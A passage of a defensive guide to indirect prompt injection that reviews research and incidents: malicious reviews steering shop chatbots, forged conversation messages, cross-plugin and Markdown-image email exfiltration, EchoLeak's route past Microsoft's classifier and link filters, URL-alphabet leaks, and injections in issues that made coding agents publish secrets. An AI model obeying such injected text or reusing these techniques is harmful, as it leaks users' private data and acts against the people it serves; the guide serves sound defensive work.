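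These results are illustrations rather than forecasts. The trial texts were mostly generic, and an attacker who tests a comment against one product, as javoriuski did, might succeed far more often. A newer model might be far better at ignoring injected instructions. The injections also wouldn't really be independent, because the same wording tends to succeed or fail repeatedly with the same model, and the owner may ask for several summaries that include the same comment. Most successes in the trials were also harmless, since a model that prints random numbers fails at its task without leaking a title.

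Relying on the model to report an injection would also be a mistake. The two closed-source models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their trials, and in six cases across the study a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

### Evidence of criminal use in 2026

Google searched Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from a very small base. Most injections seemed to be pranks or experiments, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

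Some examples were plainly criminal in purpose. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden, to get an AI ad checker to approve the page. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker. Other pages tried to make agents send money, in one case $5,000 to a PayPal account. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

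Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wants, so it classes an instruction to delete a database as critical. Google found similar destructive commands and thought them unlikely to succeed. For a particular product, the inventory is a better guide than either judgement. The channel assistant has no tool that can access a database or make a payment, so injections that ask for those actions can at worst spoil its summary. An injection that asks for a friendly reply with a link in it could do more damage, though it would rank much lower on a severity scale.

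The clearest evidence of a criminal market is *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint. Its researchers found people on closed criminal forums advertising tools that generate indirect injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. One places instructions in a meeting invitation so that an assistant will read them when it summarises the invitation, which can appear in the victim's calendar without being accepted.

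Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not yet seen criminals use them regularly or at scale, perhaps because deceiving people directly still works so well. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, so it has some reason to stress the threat, but its report includes screenshots of what the tools produce. None of the four advertised products generates comments or reviews, but a buyer wouldn't need one that did, since anyone can paste the same kind of text into a comment box.

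## Passing comments and reviews to the model

Once builders know which outside text an integration reads, they can decide whether and how to pass it to the model. They can leave the text out, put tags around it, or choose the role label it arrives under. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from shop chatbots. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add an AI chatbot to a website, then tested the effect of a malicious review in each layout they had found.

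### One question, six layouts

Suppose a shopper asks a water bottle shop's chatbot about one of the bottles. The plugin searches its stored copy of the shop's pages and finds a passage about that bottle that includes a customer's review. The context already holds the shop's instructions under the system role, the chatbot's greeting under the assistant role and the shopper's question under the user role. The plugin can add the review to this context in several ways.

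| Layout | Where the review goes | Whose words it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Nowhere: the plugin passes on only the shop's own description | – |
| Appended to the system prompt | Directly after the shop's instructions, in the same message | The developer's |
| System role | In a new message after the shopper's question | The developer's |
| Assistant role | In a new message after the shopper's question | The chatbot's own |
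| User role | In a new message after the shopper's question | The shopper's |
| Tool role | In a new message after the shopper's question | A search tool's |

A plugin can combine wrapping with any of the last five layouts. It writes one tag before the passage and another after it, for instance to mark the passage as training data. Tags are ordinary text, so a reviewer can type them too, whereas in a well-built plugin only the software can set a role label.

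Only the tool role correctly labels the review as material the software has fetched. Instruction hierarchy training also gives that role the lowest priority.

### What the plugins do with reviews

Seven of the 17 plugins were made for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and the other ten were commercial products that work on any site. Kaya and colleagues found traces of them on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, and on 17,474 by April 2025. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, they got an answer from the chatbot on 125 of them.

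They then installed every plugin on a test site. Fifteen of the 17 came with a scraper, a program that copies text from web pages, and these scrapers collected third-party content along with the shop's own. Most removed the HTML and kept all the visible text, which meant losing the page structure. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, compliance was much lower when that structure was present.

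Seven of the 15 plugins inserted the scraped text as system messages. Four used the assistant role, three used the user role, and one used the tool role because it relied on OpenAI's own retrieval tool. For the WordPress plugins, the researchers could read these roles in OpenAI's request logs. For most of the commercial plugins, they had to ask the chatbot which role a passage had come under, repeat this for five products and take the majority answer. A chatbot's answer about its own context is weaker evidence than a log, so a few of these roles may be wrong.

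To see whether reviews reach chatbots on real sites, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting any content, the researchers asked the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

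The true number is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. But all 100 shops used the same plugin, so 13% is not an estimate for chatbot websites in general.

### One malicious review, eleven models

For the controlled test, Kaya and colleagues built a local copy of a plugin's main functions and loaded it with 35 product pages from Nalgene, which makes reusable bottles. They added a malicious review to one page. The review began with the product's name, so that a question about that bottle would retrieve it, followed by an instruction for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and present the results with links. An innocent shopper then asked about the bottle. They counted the attack as a success only if the model searched for the rival's name and included links from the results in its answer.

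The researchers used five models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. They did 10 runs for every combination of model, layout, tags and system prompt, for a total of 2,940 runs. Only OpenAI's models accepted a second system message, so the figures for that layout cover only those five models.

The system prompts were based on those of working chatbots. The basic one told the model to act as a sales agent and set few limits on unrelated tasks. The hardened one forbade tasks outside the chatbot's role and data, and a third version also forbade coding. Each cell below gives the average success rate without tags, then with tags.

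| Where the review went | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, no coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended to the system prompt | 41% / 39% | 35% / 30% | 32% / 28% |
| System role (OpenAI only) | 38% / 8% | 24% / 2% | 24% / 4% |
| Assistant role | 15% / 18% | 10% / 21% | 15% / 18% |
| User role | 31% / 24% | 38% / 31% | 35% / 32% |
| Tool role | 13% / 9% | 6% / 9% | 9% / 7% |

The attack succeeded least often when the review was in the tool role, at 9% of all runs, compared with about a third when the review was in the user role or at the end of the system prompt. Six of the eleven models never followed the review's instructions when it was in the tool role.

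Kaya and colleagues' explanation is that model makers train their models to give tool output little authority, and a plugin benefits only if it labels outside content as tool output. That training places attackers' text under low-ranking roles, so it doesn't cover a plugin that puts a stranger's review under the system role. Even with the correct label, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the review's instructions in 31 of its 60 runs, more than half of all the successful attacks in the tool role.

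Results varied widely between models when the review was appended to the system prompt. Six models never followed it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 49 of 60 runs, compared with 2 of 60 under the tool role, and OpenAI's o4-mini followed it in 52 of 60. The researchers think that more advanced models are better at picking up extra instructions at the end of a system prompt, which becomes a weakness when a stranger wrote them. That is plausible, but model size alone can't explain the results, because OpenAI's large GPT-4o never followed the appended review, while Google's lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 59 of 60 runs.

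Kaya and colleagues recommend that all plugins wrap retrieved text in tags, but the benefit depended heavily on who made the model. Over all layouts and prompts, tags halved the attack's success rate for OpenAI's models, from 22% to 11%. The rate stayed at about 8% for Anthropic's models. It rose from 43% to 53% for Google's, mainly because tags made the review succeed far more often when it was in the assistant role. Builders should test tags with their own model before relying on them.

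Over all 2,940 runs, the injection success rate fell only from 24% with the basic prompt to 21% with either hardened prompt, and in the user role it rose. The paper reports a reduction of 20% to 40%, which is about right for some layouts.

All of these figures come from one review. The researchers drafted five versions of each attack text and kept the one that worked best in early trials, but they did not refine it for each model. In a smaller follow-up, blunter wording sometimes worked about four times as often. The makers have since replaced all eleven models, so the percentages describe only older models. The ranking of the layouts is more useful, if it holds for newer ones.

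### Does the tool role still help?

Advice from model makers is inconsistent. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to put untrusted content only in tool results, never in a system prompt or plain user text. It also recommends stating where the content came from and saying in the system prompt that such content must never override the user's request. Developers should keep their own instructions out of tool results, since the model may ignore them there or flag them as an attack.

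OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, written when GPT-5 was current and now filed under legacy products, warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages, which outrank user messages, and recommends putting it in user messages instead. When Kaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's older models, the user role was the worst place for the review. The injection succeeded in 27% of runs there, compared with 5% in the tool role. OpenAI's warning about developer messages is sound, but builders should probably put fetched text in the tool role when they can.

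In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, however, Gros and Gleave (2026) asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge answers to questions. They placed each answer either in an ordinary message or in the result of a made-up tool call. Other AI models wrote text meant to win a good verdict without a real answer, and revised it over seven rounds. Gros and Gleave expected the tool role to help, but it clearly helped in only one of 60 comparisons and clearly made things worse in 29. The rest showed no clear difference.

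The gap was widest in marking school maths. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake answers 28% of the time when everything was in one user message and 60% of the time when the answer was in a tool result. A warning in the system prompt not to trust the answer cut the user-message rate to 2% but did not lower the tool-result rate, which was 63%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same warning cut the tool-result rate from 91% to 28%.

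Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to treat tool results as true because search results and program output are usually right. Many of the winning texts included a claim that an earlier check had confirmed the answer. The two studies may disagree because the malicious review about water bottles contained an order, whereas many of the fake answers contained a false statement of fact. Labeling a text as a tool result could make a model less likely to follow its instructions but more likely to accept its claims.

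A review summariser is exposed to both kinds of attack. Putting reviews in the tool role may protect it fairly well from a review that demands a web search, but may do little about one that falsely reports a product recall. The judging tests ran at default settings. When the smaller version of GPT-5.4 was given more room to reason, the success rate of the same attacks through tool results fell from 97% to 27%. The judging tests also involved no harmful tool calls, so they are not a reason to move reviews back into the user role.

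Attackers can also weaken a role label through their choice of words, as in the rewording experiment from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) that Willison quoted. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on four models with openly available weights to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. When they put text written in the style of a user's request under a tool label, the probes still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text and less than 20% likely to be tool output.

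In another test, the researchers hid a command in web pages telling an agent to upload a private file, and varied only the words around it. Some versions included a claim that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probes rated least like user text and 70% in the group they rated most like it. Even when a builder correctly labels a comment's source, the comment's own claims about its origin can still influence the model.

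The label also has to reach the model. *LivePI* (2026) points out that the software running an agent may pass outside content, such as group chat messages, under a role that carries instructions. Builders should therefore read the final request the software sends to the model rather than assume that a function named "add search result" uses the tool role.

### Why strict system prompts left the tools exposed

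Kaya and colleagues also tested direct attacks, in which the attacker is a visitor to the website. An ordinary programming error in eight plugins, installed on about 8,000 sites, made these attacks easier. The visitor's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with each new message, and the server never checked that the earlier messages were genuine. A visitor could therefore forge messages from the assistant and, in seven of the eight plugins, from the system.

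The researchers tried to collect the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots by using forged messages, and obtained 219. Asking for the prompt directly worked in 1% of cases. A plugin can fix this vulnerability by keeping the conversation on the server or by digitally signing each genuine message.

In the controlled version, the researchers compared two kinds of misuse. In one, the attacker tried to get the sales chatbot to write code. In the other, the attacker targeted a tool that posts notifications to Slack, a workplace chat service. The tool's instructions named one channel and a short list of topics, but the attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads.

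| Attack | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, no coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, forged system message (OpenAI only) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Coding, ordinary user message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Notification, forged system message (OpenAI only) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Notification, ordinary user message | 37% | 38% | 37% |

Stricter prompts reduced the coding attacks but did not reduce misuse of the tool. This is probably because coding is obviously outside a sales agent's job, so a rule against unrelated tasks covers it, while sending notifications is part of the job. The attacker changed only the topic and the channel, which the general rules did not fix. The rise from 30% to 60% is harder to explain. It comes from five models with 10 runs each, so it may be specific to those models and that wording.

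Tools spread quickly after the most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025. By April, the researchers found 144 chatbots with at least one tool switched on. Web search was the most common ready-made tool, and 42 chatbots used custom tools that the site's developers had written for jobs such as tracking orders.

Kaya and colleagues propose hardening each tool's instructions separately. They had a language model add general and specific rules to the instructions. The general rules required the chatbot to ignore any text with instructions to call the tool or change the details it passes on. The specific rules were tailored to each tool, such as using only the channel and topics already configured. When the researchers repeated their attacks, success fell by 40% to 75%.

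That is a good reduction for a few minutes' work, but if it applied evenly to the 37% success rate for ordinary user messages, between 9% and 22% of attempts would still succeed. The researchers repeated their earlier attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work against an attacker who rewrites the text to get around them. The rules are still sentences in a prompt, which a model can fail to follow, while code that accepts only one channel would enforce that limit whatever the model wrote.

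### Finding the reviews on a page

A chatbot that only needs to describe products can do without reviews, and leaving them out removes this route for prompt injection. But a scraper collects the page as one long text, and site owners who use these plugins are often not programmers and may not know how to configure it to skip the reviews.

UGCBuster, a prototype by Kaya and colleagues, is meant to do this for them. Web pages are built as a tree of nested containers, and a site usually puts all its reviews in the same kind of container. UGCBuster groups the text by its position in the tree and uses a language model to look for signs of user-generated content (UGC) in each group, such as usernames, dates or a question followed by answers. It then finds the larger container that holds each group and lists the containers that the plugin can exclude.

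The researchers checked it by hand on three pages from each of 10 shops. It found the right containers every time, with one false alarm, and cost about $0.05 a page. Scanning a shop with 2,000 product pages would cost roughly $100, but most shops build their product pages from one template, so scanning a few might be enough.

The test used only thirty pages. Some had irregular or outdated HTML, but all came from shops, so the results may not carry over to forums or wikis. The detector is also a language model reading untrusted text, and a test on ordinary shop pages can't show whether a reviewer could write a review that it would misclassify as the shop's own description. Grouping should make that harder on a page with many reviews, because one hostile review would have to change the classification of a whole group, but it gives less protection when a new product has only one review. The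 method also finds only text that looks like user content, so it would probably miss a product description written by an outside seller.

For a site owner who can edit the template, naming the review container by hand is simpler and more reliable than detecting it. None of this helps the channel assistant, which has to pass comments to the model in some form in order to summarise them.

### Marking text that the model should not obey

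When an application has to pass outside text to the model, a developer can change the text's appearance so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) described three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. All three depend on a system prompt with an explanation of the marking and an instruction not to obey anything marked.

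- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking puts a special character throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which looks like a random string of letters and digits but which capable models can decode.

The Microsoft researchers tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. They used 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting cut the attack's success rate by about half from a baseline of around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% in summarising and 8% in question answering, and encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its ordinary work, so the researchers recommended it only for the strongest models.

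Hines and colleagues advised against using delimiting alone, because an attacker who learns the symbol can forge the end of the untrusted section, much as Mastenbrook did with quotation marks in 2022. To protect datamarking from a similar attack, they recommended generating a new random marker for every request. A marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N* has *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible values. With five characters from a set of 20, an attacker has about a 1 in 3.2 million chance of guessing the marker in one attempt.

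Another defense against the same forgery, which Anthropic recommends, is to put the comments in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The software writes each comment as a quoted string and adds an escape character before any quotation mark inside it, so the comment can't close its own quotation. A language model may still treat text inside the quotation as if it were outside, which a program that parses JSON would never do.

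An attacker often doesn't need to forge anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks on spotlighting succeeded about 1% of the time with a standard set of fixed injected texts, but more than 95% of the time when the researchers revised their attack in response to how the defended system behaved. Human testers produced another 265 successful attacks. A related defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. One text that beat it presented the malicious action as a step the system required before it could do what the user wanted, and a secret marker does nothing to stop that kind of attack.

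The paper describes spotlighting as a matter of delimiters, so its figures may not apply to datamarking or encoding, but there are reasons to expect similar trouble with those methods. Google tried a version for Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, it kept the model from recognising those phrases as commands rather than helping it identify them as a stranger's words, and other phrases might still work. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoDojo* that marking and similar methods make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction, but "do not change what counts as instruction-like text".

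Training the model together with its delimiters may work better. *LTBD* (2026) describes delimiters that a model learns during training, and an attack that surrounds the injected text with forged copies of them. The attack succeeded at most 0.48% of the time on two small open models and never on two others. But the training included the same five forgery patterns, so the result is weak evidence about patterns the models had not seen. The method also requires retraining the model, which developers whose plugins use a commercial model usually can't do.

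For the channel assistant, the evidence supports using several defences together. The software can pass each comment in a tool result, encoded as JSON, with the display name in the same object and a note that members of the public wrote both. The system prompt can state that comments are material to summarise and that claims in them are unverified. Datamarking is worth trying if it measurably helps with the chosen model. These defences take little effort and should stop many of the generic injections that strangers leave around the web, but it would be a mistake to give the assistant more access because of them.

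### Logs, stored injections and the plugin makers' replies

Some injections will get through, and the owner then has to find the text responsible. Of the 15 plugins that scraped third-party content, 13 recorded the visitor's questions and the chatbot's answers but not the passages they retrieved. For five of these, the owner could look up the passages in the model provider's logs, but the other eight offered no way to see them. With those eight, an owner who noticed the chatbot recommending a rival's bottles couldn't tell which review had caused it, and the review would continue to affect the chatbot's answers.

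*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording retrieved inputs, tool requests, approvals, denials and outputs, so that an investigator can trace each step from a text to an action. For comments, it makes sense to also record the comment's identifier, the role it was sent under and its exact wording at the time, since its author can edit it later. The log will contain injections that can still affect a model, so anyone who asks another model to summarise the log should treat it as untrusted too.

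With an identifier, the owner can remove the comment from the site and the stored collection, which may hold more than one copy. In the test by Kaya and colleagues, as in OpenAI's retrieval tool, the software cut pages into 600-token passages, each sharing 300 tokens with the next, so most sentences were stored twice. Deleting only the passage in the log would leave a second copy that a similar question could retrieve. It is safer to delete everything derived from the page, including saved summaries, then scrape the cleaned page again and repeat the question that set off the attack.

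In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of the eight plugins that accepted forged conversations. Four replied within three days. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved its conversation records to the server and introduced stricter prompt templates. The maker of the second most popular acknowledged the problem but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". It added a warning to its logs and left the flaw in place. The remaining makers either did not reply or had not fixed the flaw by the time the paper appeared in November 2025.

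The researchers also warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about malicious reviews. Neither had acted by then, although their plugins accounted for about 11,000 of the 17,474 websites found in April 2025.

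## Stopping injected text from using tools, links and images

Role labels and tags make a model less likely to obey a comment, but it may still do so. The injected text can then do harm only if the software carries out a tool call or some program loads an image or link in the model's answer. Developers can add controls at both points.

### How a web page led ChatGPT to a user's email

Soon after his transcript test in 2023, Rehberger looked for an injection that could do more than add a joke. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how he first noticed that one plugin's output could trigger another plugin. He opened a web page in ChatGPT, and text on the page started a flight search through Expedia's plugin without any further action from him.

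A flight search does little damage, so he chose a plugin with more authority. Zapier, a company that links online services together, offered one that could read a user's email, files and Slack messages once the user had granted access. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page with a browsing plugin such as WebPilot. The page contains the attacker's instructions.
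2. ChatGPT calls Zapier's plugin, fetches the latest email and summarises it in 20 words.
3. ChatGPT adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
4. ChatGPT tells the browsing plugin to open that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

Both plugins worked correctly, one opening pages and the other fetching email for a user who had authorised it. Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery after cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site or device on the visitor's behalf. In the plugin version, content from one plugin makes the model call another plugin with the user's authority, so the model is the confused deputy.

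Zapier promptly added an authenticated confirmation, in which its service checked that the user had approved the action. Embrace The Red stresses the authentication because an injection could have made ChatGPT itself open an ordinary confirmation link in the chat.

The fix protected only Zapier's users. Rehberger also proposed that, as a general rule, no plugin should trigger another by default and users should see which plugin is about to run and what data it will receive. Blocking these calls makes plugins less convenient, since people install several partly so that an assistant can find an event on a web page and put it in their calendar. OpenAI has since replaced plugins, but the same chain is possible in any assistant that can read outside pages, open private data and request a web address.

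### What plugins, users and platforms can do to one another

Attacks may also come from sources other than outside content. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) assumed that plugins, users and the platform might each attack the others. They examined 268 plugins that OpenAI's store offered on 6 June 2023, along with a few later ones. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, then tried out the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. The table gives some of the attacks they listed and the number of plugins that showed a potential for each.

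| Attacker | Victim | Attack | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | User | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plugin | User | Collect more personal data than the job requires | 35 |
| Plugin | User | Manipulate the user, for example with false or self-serving recommendations | 37 |
| User | Plugin | Overload the plugin's server with requests | 1 |
| Plugin | Platform | Take control of the chat session | 6 |
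| Platform | Plugin | Divert requests meant for the plugin | 1 |
| Plugin | Another plugin | Attract requests meant for the other plugin | 12 |
| Plugin | Another plugin | Alter the data the other plugin receives, or trigger it | 2 |

Iqbal and colleagues note that these counts could be the result of bugs, poor practice or badly defined interfaces, so they don't show that any developer meant harm. One plugin for managing servers asked users for their passwords or private keys, which would be dangerous even if the developer were honest, because someone might break into the developer's systems.

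The figures describe a store that no longer exists, but the pairs of attackers and victims are still a useful checklist. A channel owner who installs a comment summariser has to trust its supplier as well as the commenters, and the supplier can put text into the context more directly than any commenter.

### Hostile tool descriptions

A model chooses a tool by reading its description, which the platform adds to the context when the user enables the tool. Iqbal and colleagues found that AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction to always reply in English. With the plugin enabled but unused, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language. An instruction in a tool's description to copy private messages into the model's requests would reach the model in the same way.

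A plugin's description can also divert requests to that plugin. Lexi Shopper, which recommended products from Amazon, had the word "Amazon" in its description, and ChatGPT sent it requests even when the user had asked for no third-party service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting assistants to tools and data, has a similar design. A program called an MCP server gives the assistant a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The GitHub connector that exposed private projects in 2025 is an MCP server. The assistant's software normally passes the descriptions to the model, so a server's operator can influence a session even if the model never calls any of that server's tools. The operator can also change a description after the user has approved it.

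A builder can therefore list tool descriptions as untrusted content, connect only the servers a feature needs, and read the full text that the model will receive. That text may differ from what the user sees, as it did with OpenAI's plugins, which had one description for people and another for the model. The software can also store an approved copy of each description and refuse to load a tool whose description has changed. This check does not cover the tool's results, or a server that starts behaving differently under the same description.

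### Images, links and previews

An assistant with no tools can still leak data through its answer. Most chat windows convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into headings, links and images. An injection can get the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends in private data. When the chat window automatically requests the image, the server records the address, and the user may see only a broken image.

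Rehberger reported this flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which domains a page may load material from. ChatGPT didn't begin checking whether images were safe to display until December. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) found it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from outside domains. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger later found ways around the check, and OpenAI had left the check out of its macOS and iOS apps.

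A link leaks data in the same way once the user clicks it, as in the Ask Studio attack. The user may not see the data even by looking closely at the link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack in which a phishing email made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

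In messaging apps, a link can leak data without anyone clicking it. Slack and Discord fetch addresses that appear in a chat to show a title and preview image. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that a chatbot there can leak data as soon as it posts its answer. An app that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages, but the builder has to know about the setting. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. A builder should test every app in which answers can appear, because an answer that is harmless in one may cause a leak in another.

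The simplest control is to display the model's answer as plain text, without images or working links. Users lose the links, but the application can restore many of them safely. For example, the model can return a comment's number and the code can build the link, so the model never writes the address. Plain text does not stop users from copying a malicious address into a browser or believing a false notice in the answer.

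### EchoLeak

In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim Labs used an email divided into sections on staff matters. Copilot could read the victim's email and internal files, and the attacker only had to send a message. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses Aim Labs' findings to explain how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

Microsoft had a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions in incoming content. The attackers worded the email as a request to the employee who received it, rather than to an AI, and the classifier let it through. They also wrote in the email that the answer should not mention it, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect an outside message.

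Copilot could not send email, so the attackers had it put the stolen data into a link. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only when the address came straight after the link text, as is usual in Markdown. It missed links with the address listed separately at the bottom, which Markdown also allows. At this stage the victim would still have had to click the link.

Changing the link to an image meant the user no longer had to click, but the browser blocked the image because the attackers' server wasn't on Copilot's list of approved domains. A Microsoft Teams preview service was on the list, and it would fetch any outside address passed to it. So the attackers sent the image request through Teams, which forwarded the data to their server.

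EchoLeak was "zero-click", but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

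Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from an AI system in public use. That is doubtful, since Rehberger had taken email out of ChatGPT in 2023, also without a click. EchoLeak is more useful as evidence of how link filters and lists of approved domains can fail. The link filter searched the model's text for only one link notation, when it could have converted the Markdown first and then checked every address in the resulting page. The list of approved domains included a service that forwarded requests anywhere.

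Browser rules also can't stop a request that starts outside the browser. In ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, an email contained hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request would not necessarily have appeared in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring software on the user's computer. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. A builder needs to check addresses where the request is sent from, which may be a server.

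### From approved sites to known addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. A short list also produces frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

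OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate program with no access to users' conversations crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can load a recorded address automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the agent must try a different site or the user must approve loading it after seeing a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the system can show the user the information it is about to send, or block the request.

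This is a much better test than a site's reputation, but an attacker can still extract data through which addresses the agent opens. Rehberger described the trick in 2023, and OpenAI's own paper acknowledges it, according to Embrace The Red. Suppose the attacker's blog has 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. Injected text can tell the agent to spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. Each visit reveals one character, or about 5.2 bits, so a 40-character video title takes 40 visits. If the blog had a page for each of several thousand common words, an eight-word title might take only eight visits.

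Rehberger suggests that the software either refuse to open the same address twice in a session or reuse a stored copy of the page. That would stop a simple alphabet of pages, since most titles repeat letters. An attacker could instead use a different set of pages for each position in the title. For 40 characters this takes 36 × 40 = 1,440 pages, which a large site could hold, though the model would have to follow a long and odd set of instructions correctly. A one-word answer to a sensitive question needs only one visit, which the check would allow. The check greatly reduces how much data can leave, but a builder shouldn't assume it stops all leaks.

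### Comments that steered coding agents in 2026

Code repositories combine public comments with private data and powerful tools. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a team describe a job in ordinary language for an AI agent to run whenever something happens in a repository. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack by the security company Noma on a workflow that read public issues, posted comments and could read the organisation's other repositories.

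The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. When an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its text in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but after repeated attempts the researchers got past them by adding a single linking word to the request.

Levi writes that the attacker needs no access or credentials. This is slightly overstated, because the attacker needs a GitHub account to open an issue, and the organisation must have given the workflow access to its private repositories. The demonstration used the researchers' own repositories, so it doesn't show how many organisations had set up their workflows this way.

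Three months earlier, SecurityWeek had reported on a group of attacks called Comment and Control against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. To target Anthropic's security reviewer, the attackers put the injection in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The agent ran commands, found credentials and published them as a security finding or in a log. Text in an issue and its comments led Google's agent to reveal a complete API key, a password that programs use.

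Least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its job requires, is the most reliable control in these cases. If Noma's workflow had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had no private file to post. The agents in Comment and Control could not have revealed keys that were not in their environment. An agent often needs some credentials, but the builder can keep them in a separate program that makes the authorised requests for the agent.

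Stopping injected text from using tools is harder when an assistant has its user's permissions. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text in Microsoft's code-hosting service that gets an agent to open sensitive data using a developer's permissions. The same text can do more damage when a senior developer runs the agent.

When a job needs both public comments and private files, the builder can split it into two sessions. One session reads the public issues and has no access to private code or to tools that change anything. The other can open private code and post, but never receives the issues. A number or a choice from a fixed list is much safer to pass between them than a free-text summary. Information-flow control automates this separation by tracking where data came from and restricting where it can go.

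### Changed details and saved instructions

An attacker can misuse a permitted tool by changing the details of a call to it, as with the website chatbots' Slack notifications. Iqbal and colleagues describe a similar risk when several plugins work on one request, because the first can influence what the model sends to the next.

The best protection is for the software to fill in as many details as possible itself. If the owner clicks "reply" under a comment, the code already knows which comment the reply belongs to, so the model doesn't need to supply the comment's number. For details the model has to choose, the code can accept only values from a fixed list, such as three approved Slack channels. Neither method works for the wording of a reply, because a scam is also valid text.

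An injection can also use the model's memory tool. If an injected comment gets the model to save an instruction for later conversations, deleting the comment does not remove the instruction, which may take effect in a session with no other untrusted content.

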